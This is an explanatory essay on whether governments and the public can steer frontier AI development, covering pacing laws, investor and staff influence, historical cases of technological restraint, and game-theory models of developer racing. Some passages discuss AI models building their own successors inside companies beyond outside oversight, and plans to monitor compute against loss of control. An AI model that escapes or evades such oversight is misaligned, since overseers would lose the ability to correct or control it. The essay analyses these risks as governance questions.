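# Can democratic governments and the public shape how AI develops?

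## Who decides how AI develops, and what shaping its path would mean

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, whereas most earlier systems did only one. A handful of companies, most of them American, build the most capable systems. Their decisions affect many people besides their customers. Since about 2023, citizens, legislators and some of the companies' leaders have argued over whether elected governments can change those decisions, and whether they should. The answer depends partly on facts about money and hardware, and partly on what counts as changing a decision.

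### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts each next word across trillions of words of text. After each prediction, software slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and complete tasks.

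By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). To use round numbers for illustration, a model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text would require 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. One chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,800 years. A hundred thousand of these chips would take two weeks, and a data centre housing that many chips uses as much electricity as a small city.

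The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the data, specialised staff and compute (chips, data centres and electricity) for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending also continues after pre-training, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion raised, in the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Most of the difference has to come from future sales or future investors, and both will be harder to secure for a company whose next model falls behind.

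### What a public decision could change

The trajectory of AI means how fast it develops, what kinds of systems companies build, under what conditions they release them, and who controls and profits from them. A government can change one of these without changing the others.

The pace of AI development increasingly depends on AI itself, because developers use their models to do AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic in November 2026. Its report, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI systems doing AI research probably account for most of the acceleration. In the extreme case, called full recursive self-improvement, each model would build the next without human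 help.

A country might accept the pace of AI development and still want different kinds of systems. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object to the prevailing aim of building autonomous systems that outperform people, and prefer systems that add to human creativity and cooperation. A more recent paper, *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), proposes tools that do not work by conversation, and AI designed as modular infrastructure. Research grants and government purchasing are more likely ways to pursue such changes than a limit on the pace of development, which would not change how the systems are designed.

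Conditions of release are what a developer must do or show before other people may use a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes several in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the company. But a developer can use a model internally for months without selling it, and a rule about sales would not cover that use. Amodei would let the government block internal use as well.

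Rules of this sort also affect who controls the industry. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules are bent to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argues that testing and paperwork are fixed costs that large developers can absorb and small ones cannot. This objection is much weaker against a rule that applies only above a high threshold of capability or spending than against one that also covers small models.

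### A test, worked on a 60-day wait

A public decision shapes how AI develops if it binds the leading developers, changes what they would otherwise have done, and still has an effect when rivals elsewhere are not bound by it. A law that restates current practice does not meet this standard, because developers would have done the same without it. A company's own promise may change its behavior a good deal, but it isn't binding because the company can withdraw it.

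Suppose Congress required by law that a developer that finishes a much stronger model wait 60 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei has proposed something similar, a wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend.

To enforce the law, inspectors would need access to the developer's own computers, because the forbidden use happens there, out of customers' sight. Developers could also exploit the law's wording. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could comply without losing any time by improving its model in many small steps, each below the threshold.

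How much the law would change depends on what developers already do. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The law would add 46 days for Anthropic and the full 60 for a developer with no wait.

The delay to AI progress is smaller than either number because researchers can keep using the older model during the wait. Suppose the old model lets them work at *s₁* times their unaided speed and the new one at *s₂* times. In a wait of *W* days, they complete work that would have taken *W* × *s₁*/*s₂* days with the new model, so the delay is *W* × (1 − *s₁*/*s₂*). With made-up speeds of 2 and 2.5, a 60-day wait delays progress by 12 days. With speeds of 2 and 4, it delays progress by 30 days. The law slows progress more when each new model contributes more to research,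 which is also when its supporters most want it to.

Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, models the same process more fully in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumes a wait of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. In his model, this delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by roughly two weeks and four weeks. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and nobody has yet seen the process run to completion, so their order of magnitude is more reliable than their exact values.

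Congress cannot regulate rival developers abroad. Chinese developers are narrowing the gap with American ones despite having less compute, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. US agencies accuse six of them of training on American models, though analysts think greater efficiency also helps explain the progress. If the American lead is longer than the delay caused by the law, American developers still get there first, only later, and the law has achieved its purpose. If it is shorter, the law mainly changes who gets there first.

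According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei believes the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, that the lead is nowhere near that long, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. These views are compatible on a 60-day wait but conflict on a wait of several years, which only a rule binding every competing developer at once could sustain. So the 60-day law probably passes the test, but only by weeks or months, and only on pace.

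### Who makes the decisions now

A few company leaders are closest to the decisions about how AI develops. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and described this as the company's own initiative. Anthropic's founders can expect to keep making such choices. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of shares lets them largely run the company indefinitely, and they and the employees can together overrule the trust that oversees it.

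Investors influence training runs indirectly, because leaders plan with them in mind. Reuters took the gap between the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends and the 14 days that Anthropic adopted as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. This inference is plausible, since Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offer price the week before. The prospectus also supports it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will take in outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

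Staff at AI companies have some influence because they are hard to replace. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for the means to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, influence who can train a large model and how soon.

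The US government can regulate the leading developers and restrict chip exports, but President Trump has treated tighter safety rules as a gift to China, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. In September 2026, the White House obtained a voluntary accord from the companies. The Chinese government has authority over Chinese developers, which American law cannot slow.

Voters have no direct say over how companies train AI models, but they have indirect influence when they elect presidents, legislators and the local boards that grant permits for data centres, or when they sit on juries. Companies have sometimes consulted the public directly, on terms that the companies set. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) grades such exercises by how much power they give the public: people may inform a decision, specify it subject to a veto, or make a decision that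 binds the company. In one of the paper's examples, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system, but Anthropic decided how to use them. It trained a research model on the results and used one of the principles in a model that it deployed.

### From public opinion to company conduct

For voters to change what a developer does, their opinion has to reach the political agenda, lawmakers have to pass a law, officials have to enforce it, and enforcement has to change the developer's conduct. Any of these four steps can fail. If each succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed about a quarter of the time.

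Public opinion can fail to reach the agenda even when a government asks for it. About 1.5 million people took part in France's Great National Debate of 2019, which President Macron launched in response to the yellow vest protests. In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (F&D, 2023), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore writes of this and other mass consultations that politicians were overwhelmed by the raw input or unsure what it meant, and found it easy to ignore.

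An issue can also be on the agenda without leading to a law. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill has no such provision. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the bill was still in a joint committee in early December and would lapse if the two chambers did not agree by 5 January. Requests from the companies themselves don't seem to help much either. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks without a new law after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

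Passing a statute leaves important decisions about how to implement it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine the choices California still faced in implementing its law on frontier AI a year after passing it. They expect those choices to matter well outside the state.

A company can change its conduct without much changing how AI develops. For example, Anthropic delayed pre-training by six weeks, though no law required it to. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continued.

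Time is a difficulty at every stage. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei notes that four years earlier, models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code that the big AI companies use. A law that takes two years to draft, pass and enforce may end up governing systems that didn't exist when it was drafted.

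### Three views of what the public can do

Some people think the path of AI development is more or less fixed. They argue that the science is there to be discovered and the rewards are enormous, so if one company or country declines to build something, another will soon build it. On this view, politics can at most change when a technology is built and who builds it first.

Others hold that governments can steer development itself. Landemore argues that people who fear rule by algorithm overlook the political ability societies still have to shape AI. Amodei says the size of the risk of disaster depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. People in this camp disagree sharply about how much to intervene. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible, to allow more time for a deal with China.

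In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan focus instead on the institutions that adopt the technology. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of social transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in the essay's sense.

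Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart that shows how seriously people take AI's potential on one axis and the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects on the other. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to remove the bottlenecks. This group includes many AI chief executives and, Kapoor and colleagues argue, some of the industry's fiercest critics, who treat slower capability growth as the main protection. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously want technology to fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues credit this second group with spotting real constraints and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they fault the group for defending the status quo as an end in itself, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

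In medicine, enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, while sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds candidate drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but ask how to make them faster, for instance through testing by computer simulation. They want similar reform across other institutions, and more work on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm from AI, which they consider the most neglected defence. If they are right, the public has more power than the struggle over training runs suggests, because many bodies that govern adoption, such as drug regulators, courts and public schools, already answer to the public.

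The difficulty for this view is that one danger arises before anyone outside the company adopts anything. A model that helps build its successor does so inside the company, where no hospital or regulator can block its use. METR's finding of a doubled pace suggests that this has begun. But when Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Both results can be true, since AI may double the speed of research that people direct without being able to direct research itself. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly as models improve. If the agents start to pass, institutions that govern adoption would act too late to deal with this danger, and the case for a rule on development itself, such as the 60-day wait, would be much stronger.

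## Whether a technology's path is fixed in advance

A rule such as the 60-day wait is worth debating only if AI could develop in more than one way. Strong technological determinists think it can't, because physical constraints and economic incentives settle which technologies people build and roughly when. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this view to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces and sells them to leading AI labs for training models, with the long-term goal of automating all valuable work. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, so they gain if readers accept its conclusion. That is a reason to check the premises closely, though it doesn't make any of them false.

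### The argument for inevitability

Each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Barnett and colleagues argue that once the earlier technologies exist, somebody soon invents the next one. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

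Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find in time.

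A society might still discover a technology and decline to use it. The essay argues that people can give up a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, but that competition will defeat efforts to stop one that brings quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad when Britain banned the export of industrial machinery. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

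The last step in the argument is to show that AI which replaces workers has this kind of advantage over AI which assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If the same is true of nearly every job, companies and countries that automate fully will outcompete the rest, and the only choice is whether to speed up full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

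### What the history of invention supports

Simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that no single inventor was indispensable. They are weaker evidence that inventions always come soon after they become possible, because a list of inventions leaves out everything people could have invented but didn't.

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* collects cases of this second kind. (Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep individuals economically competitive, so he has a commercial interest too.) The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built good roads, but made no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The Romans made exceptionally durable concrete, but the recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

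A determinist can answer that carts did reach Mexico eventually. Drago objects that no evidence could count against a theory that allows for any length of delay. He also complains that, under this theory, every abandoned technology must have been of little use. This second complaint goes a little too far, since we can estimate a technology's advantage before knowing whether anybody built it. But Barnett and colleagues don't say how large or how quick an advantage has to be before restraint becomes hopeless, so their claim is hard to test on a new case.

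Although they don't say so, their GPT-4 example also implies that if the supply of computing power determines when a model becomes possible, anyone who can limit that supply can change the date.

### Competition as a filter

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, studied technological determinism as an academic. He explained his view in a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Scholars who study one invention closely tend to find people arguing and choosing between designs, while those who study whole centuries tend to find trends that nobody appears to control. Dafoe thinks both groups describe something real. In his view, people try many ways of living, and military and economic competition then eliminates those that can't sustain themselves. He answers an old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door,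 by saying that competition "forces us through" it.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s, gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians doubt his stronger claim that Japan forgot the technology altogether, but the country did fall far behind in weapons for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated their cannon. Within about 15 years, a revolution had brought in a government committed to modernising.

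So the Japanese did have a choice, and it lasted for generations. It ended when foreigners became strong enough to overcome the sea's protection. How long a society can abstain from a technology depends on how fast others pull ahead. Suppose rivals improve by 1% a year relative to a country that abstains. After 200 years they are about seven times as capable. At 10% a year they reach the same lead in 21 years, and at 30% in less than eight. If AI widens gaps as fast as its developers expect, a country that abstains alone will have much less time than Japan had.

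Drago is more hopeful because he thinks people can also change which technologies are competitive. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades when these cost more than fossil fuels, and growing production then brought the costs down. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that assists people. Speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones is known as differential technological development.

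Dafoe supports trying to steer a technology early in the case of AI safety research, which he compares to inventing the seatbelt before the car. But he doubts that early steering is easy in general. It requires identifying two viable paths at a moment when a modest push would decide between them, then predicting the long-term consequences of each. He also suspects that many claims about missed alternatives, such as an early switch to electric cars, understate how much better the winning technology was at the time.

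### Whether and when, and in what form

Barnett and colleagues claim that people will eventually build AI able to do every job. They also claim that nobody can change when this happens, what form the AI takes or how people use it. The two claims need separate evidence. Simultaneous invention and competition lend some support to the first. The second goes much further, and they partly withdraw it by conceding that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. They also invite others to speed up automation, which assumes that its timing can change.

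The difference matters because most proposals for governing AI concern timing, form or use. One commenter on the online forum LessWrong gave the example of a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. It will stop eventually, but the passengers care whether it brakes or hits a wall. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, uses the example of the British Empire, which it says was too expensive to last. Canada, Australia and India all left British rule, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

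In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, also published on LessWrong, Kulveit goes further and questions even the first claim. He argues that humanity coordinates poorly now but may get better at it, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies. Another commenter replied that such a change might take 100 or 500 years, while the problem will arrive in 10 to 50. The reply is persuasive about giving up a technology permanently, but several governments have shown that delaying one doesn't require a new kind of civilisation.

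### Five technologies that governments held back

American utilities eventually cancelled every nuclear reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the decline began before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. No federal law banned new plants. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) describes how regulators changed their requirements during construction, and how citizens could protest even after a plant was approved. Companies have abandoned 40 unfinished reactors in the United States since the 1980s. The paper also found that fossil fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns after Chernobyl, and that members of Congress who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power afterwards.

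Germany phased out nuclear power by law. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the government took eight of the country's 17 reactors offline, and parliament set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023. France, by contrast, began a rapid reactor-building programme in 1974 and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Both countries had access to the same technology. Their incentives differed somewhat, since Germany had far more coal, but geology didn't force either country's choice.

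Germany's nuclear phase-out was costly because coal plants and imports replaced much of the lost electricity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate that the phase-out costs society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the policy worthwhile. An earlier version estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. That version also estimated a higher total cost, $12 billion a year, so its estimate of deaths may be too high too.

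Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in nuclear plant construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States. They calculate the worldwide figure by extending the earlier construction trend. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes the two numbers behind it. By this estimate, 389 plants were never built, and each would have saved more than 800,000 years of life.

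The German research allows a rough check. About ten reactors closed in the period it covers, so each closure led to about 110 deaths a year. If each death takes away ten years of life, a reactor that runs for 38 years saves about 42,000 life years, roughly a twentieth of the estimate for each plant that was never built. Dirtier power stations and denser populations elsewhere may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. American reactor orders had also stopped before Chernobyl, so extending the construction trend probably exaggerates how many plants the accident prevented. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the total literally, and they couldn't put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller industry may have avoided.

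Even the lower estimates imply many thousands of deaths. The slowdown may also have increased the risk of accidents it was meant to reduce. Makarin and colleagues found that operators met demand by running old reactors past their planned retirement, and that these reactors were more prone to accidents.

Barnett and colleagues say nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil and gas work about as well. Those fuels do supply electricity about as well, but they pollute the air more. Voters and governments gave up a technology that would probably have left them healthier, which suggests that they have more control over technology than a determinist would expect and that they can use it badly.

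In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops, after several member governments made clear they would block them. The halt lasted until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a case against it at the World Trade Organization in 2006, but the ruling did little to expand cultivation in Europe. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and 17 of them, along with parts of two others, soon did. European farmers grow only one such crop commercially, a type of insect-resistant maize, and nearly all of it is grown in Spain and Portugal.

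Farmers outside Europe now plant about 200 million hectares of genetically modified crops. European livestock eat much of the soya, so Europe has restricted growing these crops far more than consuming them. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated in 2022 that if Europe had adopted the crops as widely as the United States, higher yields would have saved land and cut emissions by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, about 7.5% of the EU's emissions from farming.

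In the 1960s the US government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a loud boom along its whole route, and in 1964 federal officials tested the public's tolerance with 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City. Opponents of the airliner organised against the noise, the cost and possible damage to the atmosphere. In March 1971 Congress cut off the money, with the Senate voting 51 to 46. The government had spent about $1 billion, and thousands of workers lost their jobs.

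Britain and France carried on with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and they flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. The Soviet equivalent carried passengers for less than a year. In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land, and the ban stood until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. The ban helped make the supersonic airliner a poor product by closing the most valuable overland routes, though a determinist could reasonably attribute the airliner's failure to the product alone.

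Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Within a few years dozens of countries had outlawed cloning to make a baby. Britain set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The United States has no federal ban, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning isn't binding. Even so, nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 30 years since Dolly.

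Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, so any doctor who tried to clone people would have expected miscarriages and sick children. People also gave up little by not cloning, because infertile couples could turn to IVF or donors. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an apparent counterexample but discount it, since a clone takes decades to grow up and give anyone an advantage. That is a fair reason not to expect AI to follow the same course, but they also treat one generation of restraint as weak evidence. A one-generation delay in AI would be far longer than any that Amodei or Lifland has modelled.

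*Ozone-depleting chemicals.* Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam from the 1930s on. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It set dates for cutting production, restricted trade with countries that did not join and later created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers.

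A few producers cheated. Scientists detected new emissions of one CFC in 2018 and traced most of them to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply soon afterwards. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that, up to 2060, the protocol would cost $235 billion worldwide and prevent $459 billion in damage to fisheries, farming and materials, not counting health benefits.

### What made restraint possible, and whether AI is similar

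Four conditions recur in these cases: few suppliers, visible harm, an available substitute and little military value.

| Technology | Few suppliers? | Visible harm? | Substitute | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes, after accidents | Coal, gas, later renewables | Some, through links to weapons |
| Modified crops in the EU | Yes, a few seed companies | No, mostly feared | Conventional seed | None |
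| Supersonic airliner | Yes, one US project | Yes, sonic booms | Ordinary jets | Little |
| Reproductive cloning | No, many capable laboratories | Yes, in animals | IVF and donors | Little |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, the ozone hole | Other refrigerants and propellants | Little |

Restraint at least partly worked in all these cases, so they can't show on their own which conditions mattered. By contrast, nine countries now have nuclear weapons, even though the weapons had few suppliers and their harm was plain from 1945. They had no substitute, and their military value was enormous. This suggests that the last two conditions matter most, although a handful of cases can't establish it. Restraint has still had some success with nuclear weapons. The number of warheads has fallen by more than 80% since the 1980s, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

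Frontier AI models and chips come from few suppliers, and *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that relies on this. Governments would track chip production, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and prohibit training above a set amount of computation. People could keep using existing models. But if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, governments would also have to monitor the much smaller clusters able to run it. Control that relies on there being few suppliers is therefore most workable before such a model exists, when the public has least reason to demand action.

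Advocates of a slowdown worry most about a loss of control over AI, but that harm is still a forecast, and there is no visible damage comparable to the ozone hole. Fear was enough to keep genetically modified crops out of European fields, but conventional seed was always available, and few Europeans felt they were giving anything up.

Whether AI has a substitute depends on what a government wants to restrain. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that nothing else could do what fully automated labour would do. Drago proposes AI that assists people, and very capable systems for narrow tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but he admits he can't guarantee these would keep up. A slowdown requires less of a substitute, because anyone denied next year's model can still use this year's. That makes a delay easier to accept than a ban, at least for customers who don't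 compete with someone who has the newer model.

AI's military value is the greatest obstacle to controlling it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI, and Dafoe's account implies that a country that abstains alone will come under pressure to adopt it. A common rule would reduce that pressure, but rivals have to agree to it. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux's conclusion from that failure that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A limit on AI that left American developers permanently ahead would give China the same reason to refuse.

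## How competition between developers sets the pace

A developer that moves faster than its rivals keeps all the lead it gains. If its speed also makes a disaster more likely, it bears only part of the expected harm, because the disaster would hit its rivals and the public too. Suppose three companies can each earn $10 billion by speeding up, but each one that does so adds $24 billion in expected losses, split equally among the three. Each company speeds up, because it gains $10 billion and bears only $8 billion of the expected losses it adds. Once all three have done so, each has gained $10 billion but faces $24 billion in expected losses.

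*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first well-known formal model of this problem for AI. In the model, several teams each decide once how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish wins. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about each other's progress.

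### When both firms would rather slow down

Real companies can watch their rivals and adjust their plans. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms that can do this could slow down without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is all the progress it has made so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. While the more capable firm is above it, both face a hazard λ, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

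A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability grows, and shrink at the smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β.

Suppose the firms start level with each other, exactly at the threshold, and λ is the same however far above it they go. They can both pace, which means advancing at speed *g* so that safety keeps up. Profits then grow at *g*(α − β) with no risk. If investors discount future profits at rate *r*, each dollar of current annual profit gives the firm a value of 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Or they can both race at full speed. Profits grow faster, but the chance of losing everything works like an addition to the discount rate, so the value is 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Pacing pays at least as well when

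*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the risk that both firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the growth they give up. The discount rate cancels out. With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the condition is λ ≥ 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or about a 9.5% chance of disaster in a year of racing. At a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, each firm is worth 5 times its current annual profit if both pace and 4 times if both race. At a hazard of 0.05, racing raises that value to 6.7 times profit, while pacing keeps it at 5.

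These firms count only their own lost profits, but the public would lose far more in a disaster. Citizens could therefore reasonably want pacing at a hazard well below 0.1, a level at which both firms would still prefer to race.

The condition determines which outcome the firms would choose together, but firms acting separately can end up with the worse one. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. Pacing can be an equilibrium once the hazard reaches the same (1 − *g*)(α − β), because below that level either firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. But racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 with these numbers. A leader who slows down alone gives up growth at rate α and gets nothing back through β, because its rival keeps racing.

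| Hazard per year | Both firms are better off | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Pacing | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing | Pacing |

Between 0.1 and 0.25, two firms can race towards a disaster that both would prefer to avoid. A government could help them without forcing them to do anything they dislike, since each firm mainly needs confidence that the other will slow down. Below 0.1, the firms would oppose even a rule that binds every competitor at once, and the demand for it would have to come from voters.

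Restraint also depends on acting early. In the model, if safety is already far behind, the leading firm races forever because waiting for safety to catch up would take a long time and leave it exposed to the hazard throughout. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms then give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 0.1 to 0.02 and the other from 0.25 to 0.05.

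### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. To allow for the internal use of unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm can then agree to pace, secretly race, and build a lead before its rival finds out. The rival can respond by racing too, but by then it can only stop the gap from growing.

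Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing survives. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard of 0.15, the limit is about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.12 it falls to about eight months, which is uncomfortably short when AI companies can keep a model to themselves for months.

This result differs from the 2016 finding, that information makes a race more dangerous, because teams in the older model choose only once. A team that learns of a close rival can only respond by cutting its own safety. Firms that choose repeatedly can punish a broken promise if they can see it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside the companies to report on internal progress.

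### Eighteen months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development and how much one company could achieve by slowing down. The model has three identical companies and covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts 5% of its compute into safety and divides the rest between serving customers and researching more capable models. One company then wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning.

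| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company holds back | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row would maximize the three companies' combined value. Research continues even at a share of 0.06%, because compute doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, that share is more compute than the company had in total at the start.

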